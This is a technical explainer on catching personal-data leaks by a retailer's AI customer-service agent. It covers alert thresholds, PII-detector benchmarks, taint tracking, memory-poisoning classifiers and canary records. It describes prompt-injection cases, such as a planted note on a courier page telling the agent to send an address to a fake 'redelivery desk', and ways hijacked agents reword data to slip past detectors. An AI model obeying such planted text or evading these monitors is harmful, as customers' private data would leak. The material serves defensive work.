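If holding a harmless email costs $5, for the reviewer's time and the customer's wait, and a missed leak costs $500, the retailer should hold any email with more than a 5/505, or about 1%, chance of being a leak. Some of the emails it holds will therefore be about 99% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about banks. Refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is most likely legitimate, because the bank loses the whole amount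 if it approves a fraud.

The minimum probability depends on how the system responds to an alarm. If blocking a harmless email costs $50, because the customer never gets her answer and has to call, the minimum rises to 50/550, or about 9%. Holding 300 harmless emails a day costs $1,500 and stopping nine leaks prevents $4,500 of damage, so a detector with a precision of only 3% saves more than it costs. Blocking those 300 emails would cost $15,000, which is more than the damage prevented.

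This seems to contradict Axelsson's demand for much higher precision, but the cost rule assumes that reviewers recognise a real leak when they see one. If bored reviewers approved two of every three real leaks, the holds would prevent only $1,500 of damage and the retailer would barely break even. Low precision makes such carelessness more likely, so the cost rule alone allows too many false alarms.

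The minimum probability should be compared with the probability that a call just above the threshold is a leak. The detector's overall precision is higher than that, because it is an average over all flagged calls, including those more likely to be leaks. The costs should also be measured from the same starting point, since Elkan shows that using different ones can produce contradictory results. Catching a real leak also takes a reviewer five minutes, so the $500 should be what the retailer saves after paying for the review.

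### Rescaling a score to the real attack rate

The rule requires the actual probability that a call is an attack, but a detector's score usually reflects how common attacks were in its training data. Suppose half the training examples were attacks, and the detector gives a call a score of 0.9. That score may have been an accurate probability for the training data, but it is far too high for the retailer's traffic, where attacks are much rarer.

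Elkan derives a correction for a change in the base rate. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use an equivalent version for medical predictions, which is easiest to apply with odds, meaning the probability of a leak divided by the probability of no leak. If π₀ is the attack rate in the training data, then

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

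A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1 and the retailer's are 1 to 2,999, so the new odds are 9 to 2,999. The real probability is about 0.3%, which is too low to justify even a hold. The call would need an original score of about 0.97 to reach the 1% minimum for a hold, and about 0.997 to reach the 9% minimum for a block.

The correction assumes that the retailer's attacks and harmless calls each look like their counterparts in the training data, and that only the attack rate differs. It also assumes that the original score is an accurate probability, which a language model's suspicion rating from 1 to 10 is not. The retailer therefore has to check the formula's threshold on its own traffic before using it.

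### When nobody knows the attack rate

The retailer can make a decision without knowing exactly how many sessions attackers reach each day. Ten is only an assumption, and attackers can change the rate whenever they like. Axelsson admits that his own base rates are subjective too. The retailer can instead calculate precision over a range, here from one to 100 attacked sessions a day, with recall still at 90%.

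| Attacked sessions per day (assumed) | Precision at FPR 1% | Precision at FPR 0.1% | Precision at FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% | 23% |
| 10 | 3% | 23% | 75% |
| 100 | 23% | 75% | 97% |

Precision varies greatly from row to row, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. At an FPR of 1%, every row has about 300 a day because nearly all the traffic is harmless. The retailer can therefore plan its reviewers' workload without knowing the attack rate.

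Some decisions are also the same across the whole range of attack rates. With the costs above, holding emails at an FPR of 0.1% costs $150 a day in false alarms and prevents an average of $450 of damage even with one attack a day. At an FPR of 1%, the holds cost $1,500 a day and lose money unless attackers reach at least four sessions a day. A retailer that doesn't know its attack rate should prefer a detector with the lower FPR, unless that detector loses most of its recall. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging a model's performance over a plausible range of rates, which gives a single score for comparing detectors, but the retailer should still look at both ends of the range.

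Detectors can also leave the attack rate out of their scores. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes how speaker-verification systems output a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two explanations. A leak detector could output the same kind of ratio, comparing a leak with a harmless call. The retailer would multiply it by its current estimate of the attack odds to get the odds that a call is a leak, and could change that estimate without retraining the detector.

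Estimating the rate from the alerts themselves is harder. *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment* (2023) infers how common each class is from how often a classifier chooses it. For a leak detector, that means solving for π in

share of calls flagged = πR + (1 − π)F

Subtracting the expected number of false alerts from the total is an unreliable way to estimate the attack rate when attacks are rare. The retailer gets nine true alerts and 300 false ones a day, and chance alone typically moves the number of false alerts by about 17 from day to day. Averaging over many days removes that noise but not an error in the assumed false positive rate. If the true rate were 1.03% instead of 1%, the estimated attack rate would roughly double. Counting the leaks that reviewers confirm is more reliable, but it misses any type of attack that the detector can't detect.

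The attack rate also depends on what the retailer counts as a violation. Suppose the agent sends more data than necessary in 1% of its calls, with no attacker involved. If a detector for over-sharing also had 90% recall and a 1% FPR, it would raise about 270 true alerts and 297 false ones a day, a precision of 48%. The retailer should therefore calculate precision separately for attacks and over-sharing, because a combined figure could look acceptable even if almost every attack alert were false.

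Calculating for a range of attack rates doesn't account for attackers who learn to avoid the detector. If a new kind of attack cut recall from 90% to 30% at an FPR of 0.1%, seven of the ten daily leaks would get through instead of one. The number of alerts would fall only from about 39 a day to 33, which looks like normal daily variation.

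## Finding personal data in text: patterns, checksums and trained models

The recall and false-positive rates in the retailer's calculations were assumptions. Real rates depend first on how well software can recognise personal data in text. Recognising personal data is a narrower task than recognising a leak, but if a detector misses an address in an email, nothing will prompt a check on whether the recipient is entitled to it.

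### A rule-based recogniser, step by step

Presidio is a widely used open-source detector that Microsoft originally developed. It uses regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters, to find items with a fixed format, and a language-processing library called spaCy to find names in running text (Jha, 2026, *PIIBench*). Together, the two methods cover 18 types of personal data.

A rule for card numbers shows how pattern matching works. Suppose the agent writes "We have refunded card 4111 1111 1111 1111" in an email. The pattern is sixteen digits in groups of four, so the number matches and gets a starting score of 0.3. The rule then applies a checksum, a calculation on the digits that genuine card numbers always satisfy, and discards any number that fails. This one passes, so its score rises to 0.6. The rule then searches the nearby text for words such as "card" or "Visa". It finds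 "card" and raises the score to 0.9, above the detector's threshold of 0.7. If the agent had written "your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", the score would have stayed at 0.6 and the email would have gone out.

These scores are assumed. The person who writes a rule decides how much weight to give each step, and the right weight depends on how much that step can rule out.

### What a checksum can rule out

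Card numbers use the Luhn checksum. It doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. For example, 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes with a total of 30.

For any first fifteen digits, exactly one last digit makes the Luhn total a multiple of 10, so one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the check. The check eliminates only about nine in ten false positives from serial numbers and tracking codes, although Jathanna (2026), in *SurrogateShield*, a privacy filter for chatbot users, claims that it eliminates them.

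A pattern and a checksum may not be enough for the retailer. Suppose its order numbers have 16 digits and 10,000 of its 30,000 daily outbound calls contain one. Without context words, the rule would flag about 1,000 of those calls, a hundred times the retailer's limit of ten false blocks a day. The retailer could avoid this by not issuing order numbers that pass the Luhn check.

US bank routing numbers have a similar checksum, which Jathanna also uses. It multiplies the nine digits by 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 1, 3, 7 and 1 and requires the sum of the products to be a multiple of 10. Again, about 10% of random numbers pass.

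US Social Security numbers have no checksum. The only formal test is to rule out numbers the government never issues, which are those that begin with 000, 666 or 900 to 999, have 00 as their fourth and fifth digits, or end in 0000. That leaves 898 × 99 × 9,999, or about 889 million, of the one billion possible nine-digit strings. If the courier uses random nine-digit references, about 89% of them will pass this test.

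### What context words cost

For numbers like these, a rule has to rely on the surrounding words. Jathanna's rule for driving licences, for example, flags a match only if a term such as "driver's license" appears within 60 characters.

Requiring context words lowers recall. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, measured how often such words appear in Open PII Masking 500k, a benchmark in eight languages. They looked at five types of identifier, including passport and Social Security numbers. Where they agreed with the benchmark's label, only 54.2% of texts named the type of identifier anywhere, so a rule that required the name would have missed nearly half. Looser words such as "ID" or "payment" appeared in 80.4% of these texts, but also in 27.5% of the texts where they rejected the label.

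Names and most addresses have no fixed format, so patterns and checksums can't find them. On Jathanna's test queries, patterns alone reached an F1 of 0.65. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. Adding spaCy's name recognition raised F1 by 31.5 percentage points, and adding another small model brought it to 0.97. Jathanna chose some thresholds using the same queries and acknowledges that this may inflate the result, but the thresholds alone are unlikely to explain such a large gain.

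### How a token classifier works

A trained model learns what personal data looks like from labelled examples. One common design, the token classifier, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and labels each one. OpenAI (2026) released a token classifier called Privacy Filter in April under a licence that permits free commercial use. It is small enough to run on a laptop and labels a whole text in one pass, using the words on both sides of each token.

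Privacy Filter has eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, dates, web addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four tags, for a token that begins an item, continues it, ends it or forms the whole item. A "background" tag covers all other text. The model therefore gives each token a score for each of 33 output classes (8 × 4 + 1).

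Choosing the best label for each token separately can produce an impossible sequence of labels. In this invented example, the model gives the words "14 Mill Lane" these scores, and every other class scores far lower.

| Label | 14 | Mill | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Begins an address | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Continues an address | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends an address | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Is a whole address | 0 | 0 | 0 |

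Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately would make "14" the beginning of an address, "Mill" background and "Lane" the end of an address. But once an address begins, the next token has to continue it or end it. Privacy Filter uses the Viterbi algorithm, which efficiently finds the sequence with the highest total score among those the tagging rules allow. Here that sequence is "begins, continues, ends", with a total of 7. Labelling all three tokens as background scores 5.5, so the model marks the whole address.

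Users can change this outcome with transition biases, which add or subtract points for moving from one label to the next. For example, a bonus of 1 for each step from background to background would raise the all-background total to 7.5, and the model would miss the address. This kind of bonus raises precision and lowers recall, while a penalty does the reverse. Privacy Filter has six of these biases, which control how readily it stays in background, starts, continues or ends an item, or moves straight from one item to the next. The retailer would have to choose the values by testing on its own traffic.

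Six biases are harder to tune than one threshold. To compare Privacy Filter with other detectors, Hsu and Berlin calculated each category's probability at every token and used the highest as its score for the text. The retailer could do the same and set a threshold for each category.

### How well Privacy Filter works

OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.960 on PII-Masking-300k, an artificial benchmark in six languages, with a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 98.0%. These scores are calculated per token. F1 falls to 0.926 when the model must mark the exact start and end of an item to get credit for it.

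The results on SPY, an artificial set of medical and legal questions, were much worse. Precision was only 41.4% and recall 79.5%, partly because SPY counts only data about the person asking the question. If Privacy Filter correctly recognised somebody else's name, that still counted as a false alarm. After OpenAI trained the model further on 10% of SPY's training data, precision rose to 96.3% and recall to 96.0%. The retailer must also decide whose data counts. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) warn in the August edition of OpenAI's *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* that users can change the model's labelling policy only by training it further.

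OpenAI also tested how much the model relies on context. It generated short English examples in which a phrase such as "my home landline number" appeared before the personal data, after it or not at all.

| Category | Recall with no clue | Recall with clue before | Recall with clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 58.4% | 86.3% | 70.5% |
| Email address | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Person's name | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
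| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |

The overall recall for examples with a clue before the data is uncertain, because OpenAI elsewhere reports 95.6% on what appears to be the same set of 1,181 examples. The comparison still suggests a precaution for tool calls, whose arguments may contain a phone number with no sentence around it. If the number is in a field named "phone", the retailer should pass that name to the detector along with the number.

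OpenAI's announcement describes its model as state of the art, but the company has an interest in presenting it well. Uppala (2026), at Florida State University, tested the model independently in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, running it without further training on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. The model beat Presidio on every set of personal data on which both ran, but it scored lower than OpenAI had reported. Its F1 for exact matches on PII-Masking-300k was 0.855.

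The benchmark closest to the retailer's work is a set of customer-support texts. On the English part, Privacy Filter had 84.1% recall and 46.2% precision, so more than half of the items it marked didn't match the labels. Uppala warns engineers to expect "false-positive rates of 40–55%" outside finance. These figures seem to be the share of marked items that were wrong, not the FPR, which could be far lower.

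Home addresses were a weak point here too. On the English customer-support texts, F1 was 0.98 for email addresses and 0.92 for phone numbers, but 0.39 for names and 0.30 for addresses. Some of those failures probably come from disagreement over where an address starts and ends. Even so, the model performs worst on data that the retailer's agent handles all day and that agents have leaked much more readily than passwords.

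Uppala also found that XLM-RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, overtook Privacy Filter after training on only about 100 labelled examples for customer support in French, German or Spanish, and about 500 for general English text. However, Uppala counted any overlap as a match for XLM-RoBERTa but required exact boundaries from Privacy Filter, which may exaggerate the gain. Uppala also didn't train Privacy Filter on the same examples. If the retailer labels a few hundred of its own emails, it should train both models on them and score both the same way.

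### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Detectors compared by F1 score may produce very different numbers of false alarms. In October 2026, Hsu and Berlin, who work for Cisco's AI security business, published a comparison that avoids this problem. They ran four detectors, including their own, on 100,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs. For each detector and category, they chose the lowest threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of conversations. They then measured recall at those thresholds on two benchmarks, Open PII Masking 500k and Nemotron-PII.

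Cisco's detector has 141 million parameters and covers 12 types of identifier. One part predicts which types appear anywhere in the text, and another marks their positions. The system keeps a marked item only if the first part also predicted its type. This filters out many lookalike numbers, so the second part can use a lower threshold and find more genuine identifiers.

Two of the rival models, from NVIDIA and Fastino, belong to the GLiNER family. A GLiNER model takes category names as input along with the text, so the retailer could add "loyalty card number" without retraining the model, though it would have to check how well the model finds those numbers. The popular versions process the category names again with every text, which adds computation.

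The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives recall under Cisco's own labels, then under the benchmark's original labels. A dash means Hsu and Berlin found no clearly matching category.

| Benchmark and type | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII Masking 500k: card number | 97.6% / 95.5% | 68.5% / 57.3% | 56.8% / 41.6% | – |
| PII Masking 500k: driving licence | 90.9% / 30.6% | – | 72.3% / 18.5% | – |
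| PII Masking 500k: passport | 96.7% / 74.0% | – | 82.5% / 19.7% | – |
| PII Masking 500k: Social Security number | 92.3% / 23.7% | 49.4% / 12.6% | – | – |
| PII Masking 500k: tax number | 85.4% / 39.4% | 63.7% / 24.3% | 39.5% / 11.0% | – |
| PII Masking 500k: email address | 99.9% / 100% | 98.3% / 98.3% | 98.2% / 98.3% | 99.0% / 99.0% |
| PII Masking 500k: phone number | 90.4% / 79.7% | 80.8% / 74.3% | 93.5% / 88.6% | 94.8% / 95.3% |
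| Nemotron-PII: phone number | 99.5% / 99.6% | 98.9% / 99.1% | 91.5% / 91.6% | 86.6% / 86.8% |
| Nemotron-PII: IP address | 98.6% / 99.9% | 72.1% / 99.5% | 65.2% / 92.2% | – |

Cisco's detector had the highest recall in 11 of the 14 full comparisons under Cisco's own labels, and in 9 under the original labels. Privacy Filter was better at finding phone numbers in PII Masking 500k but worse in Nemotron-PII, so a ranking on one benchmark may not hold on another.

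On the retailer's 30,000 daily calls, an FPR of 0.1% per category would allow about 30 false matches a day in each category. Across all 12 categories, these could flag up to 360 calls if no call had more than one, compared with the 24 alerts one employee could review in two hours. The real number could be higher or lower, because WildChat conversations don't look much like a retailer's emails, and Hsu and Berlin warn that other traffic may need new thresholds. Their detector also doesn't cover names or home addresses, which are the retailer's most common personal data.

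### When two sets of labels disagree

Cisco's recall on Social Security numbers was 92.3% or 23.7%, depending only on the labels. The texts, the detector and its output were identical.

Hsu and Berlin wrote a detailed definition of each category and had GPT-5 Mini use these definitions to relabel both benchmarks. In five categories of PII Masking 500k, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the original labels. For example, the original labels treat the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, but Cisco's definition requires some sign in the text that it is one. On Nemotron-PII, the new labels mostly added items, mainly IP addresses inside web addresses. NVIDIA's model, which was trained on Nemotron's training data, missed many of these.

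The new labels are also uncertain. Hsu and Berlin had two other language models judge 50 disputed examples from each of the five categories. One model's judgements matched Cisco's labels 68% of the time and the other's 72%. Some of the rejected numbers had a recognisable national format, such as the Swiss social security format. Hsu and Berlin accept that their definitions should handle these better.

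Cisco also trained its detector on its own labels. The same labels helped to set every detector's threshold and were used to calculate the first figure in each cell, so they probably favour Cisco. Its lead under the original labels is better evidence, because the detector wasn't trained on them. When Hsu and Berlin also set the thresholds without labels, allowing each detector to flag at most 0.5% of WildChat conversations per category, Cisco's detector still came first in nine comparisons under the original labels.

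The right labels for the retailer depend on what it wants to catch. Requiring context, such as the word "passport" near a number, avoids false alarms on order numbers and courier references. But a passport number is just as useful to a thief without that context, and a hijacked agent could leave the word out.

### Why published scores conflict

Presidio's F1 ranges from 0.14 to 0.43 in the tests below, and Privacy Filter's from 0.17 to 0.96.

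| Test | What counts as a match | Presidio | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, by OpenAI | Each token | – | 0.960 |
| PII-Masking-300k, by OpenAI | Exact start and end | – | 0.926 |
| PII-Masking-300k, by Uppala | Exact start and end | 0.431 | 0.855 |
| English customer support, by Uppala | Exact start and end | 0.430 | 0.596 |
| REDACT | Any overlap, with the right type | 0.195 | 0.512 |
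| REDACT | Exact start and end | 0.145 | 0.171 |
| PIIBench | Exact start and end, with the right type | 0.139 | – |

Part of the spread comes from the matching rule. If a detector marks "Mill Lane" but leaves out "14", it gets credit for two of three tokens when tokens are scored separately, full credit when any overlap counts, and none when the match must be exact. On REDACT, Privacy Filter's score drops by two-thirds when boundaries must be exact, so it often found an item but marked too much or too little of it. That hardly matters if the retailer only wants to hold an email containing an address, but it does matter if the retailer wants to mask the address, because a missed house number would still be sent.

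OpenAI and Uppala also got different results on PII-Masking-300k under the same matching rule. OpenAI had removed some label errors and left out categories that its model, Privacy Filter, doesn't cover. It then had GPT-5.4 review the items that Privacy Filter had marked but the benchmark had not. GPT-5.4 judged about 10,000 of them to be missing labels, and people who checked 100 of these agreed every time. Excluding those items raised the F1 for exact matches to 0.942. OpenAI tried the same with items that Privacy Filter had missed, but GPT-5.4 agreed with people only 85% of the time, so OpenAI left those labels alone, and this second correction removed only apparent false alarms.

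*REDACT*, by Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), is harder because it covers much more, with 13,427 artificial records containing 51 types of personal data in 25 languages. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells workplace software that includes AI agents, but they tested only other companies' detectors. On a sample of 1,000 records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest F1 for overlapping matches (0.636), ahead of GPT-4.1 (0.597), Privacy Filter (0.512), a GLiNER model (0.320) and Presidio (0.195).

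Only 40 of those 1,000 records were in English. Presidio needs a suitable language model for each language, which probably explains some of its low score. REDACT also labels a full name three times, once as a whole and once for each part, so a detector that marks "John Smith" as one person may miss the separate labels for "John" and "Smith".

Some of REDACT's labels would be wrong for a leak detector. REDACT labels already masked items such as "[NAME]" as obfuscated personal data, so a detector gains recall by marking them. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to ignore placeholders. If a filter at the retailer has replaced the customer's name in an email with "[NAME]", the email no longer leaks that name, so flagging the placeholder would be a false alarm.

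Low scores on PIIBench may be due more to problems with the benchmark than to weak detectors. Jha, an independent researcher, merged ten public datasets into 48 categories and tested eight systems, all of which scored below 0.14. But 873 of the 3,383 labelled items in the test were financial terms from company filings, such as revenue and assets. These aren't personal data, and Presidio has no category for them. Presidio also scored only 0.13 on email addresses, which are among the easiest items to find with a pattern. Such a low score suggests that some matches failed when Jha converted labels and text positions between systems.

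PII-TRACE (2026) uses multilingual conversations with AI assistants, labelled by language models. According to Hsu and Berlin, it shows that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag a lot of harmless traffic. Most benchmarks can't reveal this because they are full of personal data. REDACT, for instance, averages 24 labelled items per record, while under Cisco's labels only 0.41% of WildChat conversations contain a phone number. As with rare attacks, the same detector will have much lower precision when the data it searches for is rare.

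Most of the retailer's emails contain a name or an address, but few of its web requests should contain personal data apart from a tracking number. Personal data in a web request is therefore more suspicious than in an email, but a larger share of the detector's matches in web requests will be mistakes.

### Altered formatting, other languages and paraphrase

Detectors do worse when the text differs from their training data. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on nine kinds of altered formatting, such as unusual spacing. Recall ranged from 63% to 98% and precision from 27% to 95%, though some of the test sets had only a few dozen examples, so these figures are rough. Precision can fall along with recall because the model may break an altered item into pieces and assign them to the wrong categories.

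Rules can be even more sensitive to changes in form. On REDACT, Presidio found 23% of items written in full but only 2% of partial ones, such as a name shortened to an initial or the last four digits of a number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%, though both did worse on masked or distorted items. A language model costs more to run than a pattern or a small classifier, so the retailer might use one only on calls that already look suspicious.

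The evidence on other languages is mixed. In OpenAI's tests on artificial text in 13 languages beyond the benchmark's six, recall ranged from 80% for Hausa to 93% for Portuguese. In examples with a clue before the data, recall was between 72% and 82% in 11 other languages, compared with 96% in English. Uppala reports F1 scores of only 0.04 for Farsi and 0.03 for Ukrainian.

However, Uppala's figures come from a general benchmark of names in encyclopedic and news text, where the score was only 0.40 even in English. Privacy Filter is meant to mark the names of private people, and many people named in such texts are public figures. The drop in score may therefore exaggerate how badly the model would do on a Ukrainian customer's email. The retailer should still test every language its customers use, because an average score can hide a language in which the detector hardly works.

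Paraphrase is harder still, because a detector can only mark types of data it has a category for. Privacy Filter has no category for purchases or health, so it would miss the note about the returned maternity dress even if the model worked perfectly. Language models can search for broader types of data. On REDACT's most sensitive data, which includes health, religion and criminal offences, recall was 74% for GPT-4.1, 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7% for Presidio. Vats and colleagues caution that their artificial records may state such facts more plainly than people do.

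Recall also falls when the clue that identifies personal data is far from the data itself. OpenAI wrote conversations in which a user announces a code word for an account number, then much later gives the number beside the code word. Privacy Filter missed more of these numbers as the distance grew. A detector that checks one email at a time would not see the announcement if it came in an earlier email.

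These weaknesses matter less when an agent shares too much by accident, because it usually copies names, addresses and numbers in their ordinary form. But an attacker who has hijacked the agent can tell it to reword or reformat the data, so the retailer should expect lower recall against attacks than in these benchmarks.

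## Following where the data came from and where it is going

Provenance tracking, also called taint tracking, records where each piece of data came from and follows it into later tool calls. When a recogniser finds an address in an email, the retailer can use the session record to see which customer's record the agent read it from a few calls earlier, and so work out whose address it is and who may have it. Tracking also works for data that a recogniser would miss, such as the note about the returned maternity dress, because it only has to detect that words from the database are going into an email.

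### How a tracker decides

A tracker for the retailer's agent would work in four steps.

1. When a tool returns data, the tracker attaches a label to each value. The label records which tool returned the value, whom it is about and who may receive it.
2. Before each outbound call, the tracker compares the call's arguments with every labelled value from the session.
3. For each match, it checks whether all the call's recipients are among the permitted readers.
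4. If they are, the call goes ahead. If not, the tracker flags it, and the retailer logs, masks, holds or blocks it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines the check in step 3 with sets. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one value, and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a message that combines the two. Let S be the set of people who may read everything in a message, and R the set who would receive it. The agent may send the message only if R ⊆ S.

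Matching is the hard part. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, a tracker that tries up to four tests, starting with the cheapest. It adds a unique random code to each tool output and looks for that code in later calls. If the code is missing, it measures how much text the output and the argument share:

overlap = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the shorter text

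A common subsequence is a series of characters that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Because of the gaps, almost any short phrase is a subsequence of a long customer record, so the retailer should look for unbroken runs of matching characters instead.

NeuroTaint's third test compares meanings. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The fourth test compares embeddings for a few sentences of the source at a time, because one relevant sentence hardly changes the embedding of a long page.

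The retailer should also normalise both texts before comparing them, by removing capitals, spaces and punctuation and expanding abbreviations, so that "14 mill ln." matches "14 Mill Lane". Short values are more likely to match by accident. The name Rose, for example, would match every email about a rose-coloured dress, so the tracker should count a first name only if another value from the same record appears with it.

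### One session, call by call

Suppose a customer called Dana writes that her parcel hasn't arrived. Dana and the courier are allowed to see her name, address, phone number and tracking number, but only Dana is allowed to see her purchase history. The courier's tracking page contains a planted note telling the agent to confirm the address with a "redelivery desk".

| Call | What the tracker finds | Who may read all of it | Recipient | Result |
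|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up Dana's record | New values, which it labels | – | – | Nothing to check |
| Request the tracking page | Exact match with the tracking number | Dana and the courier | The courier | Allow |
| Email the courier Dana's complete record | Exact matches with every field | Dana | The courier | Flag, then mask the purchase history |
| Email "14 mill ln." to the "redelivery desk" | Normalised match with the address | Dana and the courier | An unknown address | Flag and block |
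| Email Dana the new date and her address | Exact match with the address | Dana and the courier | The email address on Dana's account | Allow |

The tracker catches over-sharing and the planted instruction with one rule, although only one of them involves an attacker.

### Labels that disappear and labels that spread

The tracker loses a label when the agent rewrites data so thoroughly that it no longer matches the original. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls this semantic laundering. In its example, "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" becomes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" and then "Improved login security". A tracker that searches for "Titan" loses the confidentiality label at the first rewrite.

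The last version arguably should not carry the label, because "Improved login security" reveals almost nothing about the project. But at the retailer, the note "returned the maternity dress" could become "she is probably expecting", which is more sensitive and shares no words with the original. Comparing meanings might catch that, though it would also produce false matches, because two emails about late parcels mean much the same thing even when they concern different customers. The retailer should therefore compare meanings for free-text notes and use exact or normalised matches for names and addresses.

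Some attacks leave no matching text. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a planted search result makes an agent send its research to an outside address instead of running some code. To check whether a tool output caused a call, NeuroTaint replaces that output with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still make the call. This takes one more model query for each suspect source, and the prediction may be wrong.

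Labels can also disappear between sessions. If the agent saves a note about Dana on Monday and reads it on Thursday, a tracker that resets each session will have no record of where the note came from. NeuroTaint stores the labels alongside the saved text.

Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios to test NeuroTaint. In half of them, content from an untrusted source reached or influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%, which implies about 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios, an FPR of 8%. Its F1 was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues that relies on labels and known paths between tools. The scenarios probably favour NeuroTaint because they cover the kinds of flow it was built to find. Even a perfect flow detector would flag nearly every harmless session at the retailer unless it also checked the recipient.

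A tracker can avoid losing labels by assuming that everything the model writes may depend on everything it has read. Costa and colleagues use this rule for a basic agent, and it makes labels spread. In the case of the friend who bought a gift for someone who has since moved, the agent looks up both customers. Each customer is the only person allowed to read their own record. Nobody may read both, so from then on the agent can't email anyone, even to say that the parcel arrived on Tuesday.

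FIDES limits the spread of labels by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns a restricted value, the model receives only a placeholder, and ordinary software inserts the real value when the agent makes a call. The label stays with that value instead of covering the whole conversation. If the agent needs information about the hidden data, it can query a separate model that has no tools and can return only a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy can reasonably let the agent act on it.

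### A detector that saw only the order of calls

Looking only at which tools the agent used, and in what order, takes less work than tracking values. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested this approach on attacks that work through an agent's long-term memory. The attacker plants an instruction in a document, and the agent saves the instruction to memory. In a later session, the agent recalls it and emails data to the attacker.

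Leong trained a classifier on the order, number and names of the tool calls in 2,520 attacked sessions, without showing it any message or recipient. The classifier separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99. However, every session contained a planted instruction, so the test did not measure how well the classifier works on ordinary traffic.

Leong then ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. Each agent had zero, one, three or five harmless facts in memory, such as a meeting time, and had to email a status update to its team. In half the sessions, the agent's instructions required it to check its memory first.

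| Harmless sessions | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| No stored facts | 0% |
| One stored fact | 57.6% |
| Three stored facts | 54.9% |
| Five stored facts | 52.2% |
| Consulting memory optional | 24.7% |
| Consulting memory required | 57.6% |

The rates of 52% to 58% are averages over agents that recalled a fact and agents that didn't. The classifier had learned only one rule, which was to flag any session in which the agent recalled a fact and then sent an email. It flagged all 1,713 harmless sessions that fit this rule and no other harmless sessions.

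A successful attack has to follow that sequence if the attacker's address is available only through a logged memory lookup. But an agent that looks up a deadline and tells its team about it follows the same sequence. The two sessions differ in the recipient, which the classifier was not given. The rule also flags failed attacks, such as those on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, which recalled the planted instruction in every test but never emailed the attacker.

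The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two recent Gemini models usually consulted memory before emailing, and the classifier flagged 76% to 100% of their harmless sessions. GPT-4.1 sent its emails without looking anything up, and the classifier flagged none of its harmless sessions. When Leong replaced its exact lookups with a search tool, GPT-4.1 searched before 82.5% of its harmless emails. A retailer that measured this detector's false-alarm rate and then changed its agent's memory tool would have to measure the rate again.

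In the retailer's example, one session in 1,000 is an attack. Even the lowest average false positive rate, 24.7%, would then give a precision of 0.4% and about 2,470 false alarms a day.

Leong first published the study in June 2026 and suggested using the rule as a first filter, then checking whether the recipient is outside the organisation. Leong withdrew that advice in a later version. In 129 harmless sessions in which an agent emailed a client, supplier or auditor, the recipient check flagged every session, because all the recipients were outside the organisation. Requiring both the rule and the recipient check to trigger still flagged 58 sessions (45%).

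A leak detector therefore needs the destination as an input. Classifying it as internal or external isn't enough, because all the retailer's customers are external. A list of approved destinations would help with the courier but not with customers, because Dana's email address is an appropriate destination only for Dana's data. The tracker handles this by comparing the recipient with the label on each value. Leong didn't test such a check, so its false-alarm rate on real traffic is unknown.

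A detector based on the order of calls can also miss attacks. Some agent software searches memory automatically and adds the results to the model's input without a tool call, so the email appears in the log with no lookup before it. Attacks still succeeded in 50% to 82% of Leong's tests of this design. A value tracker would miss these attacks too, unless the retailer also logged and labelled the automatic lookups.

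### Canary records

A canary record is a fake record that the retailer plants in its database, such as one for a customer named Imogen Tarrowby of 3 Pellam Rise. She doesn't exist, so the agent has no good reason to email her details to anyone. If they appear in an outbound call, something has gone wrong. The detector only has to search for a few exact strings, and it doesn't have to judge the recipient because nobody is entitled to the data.

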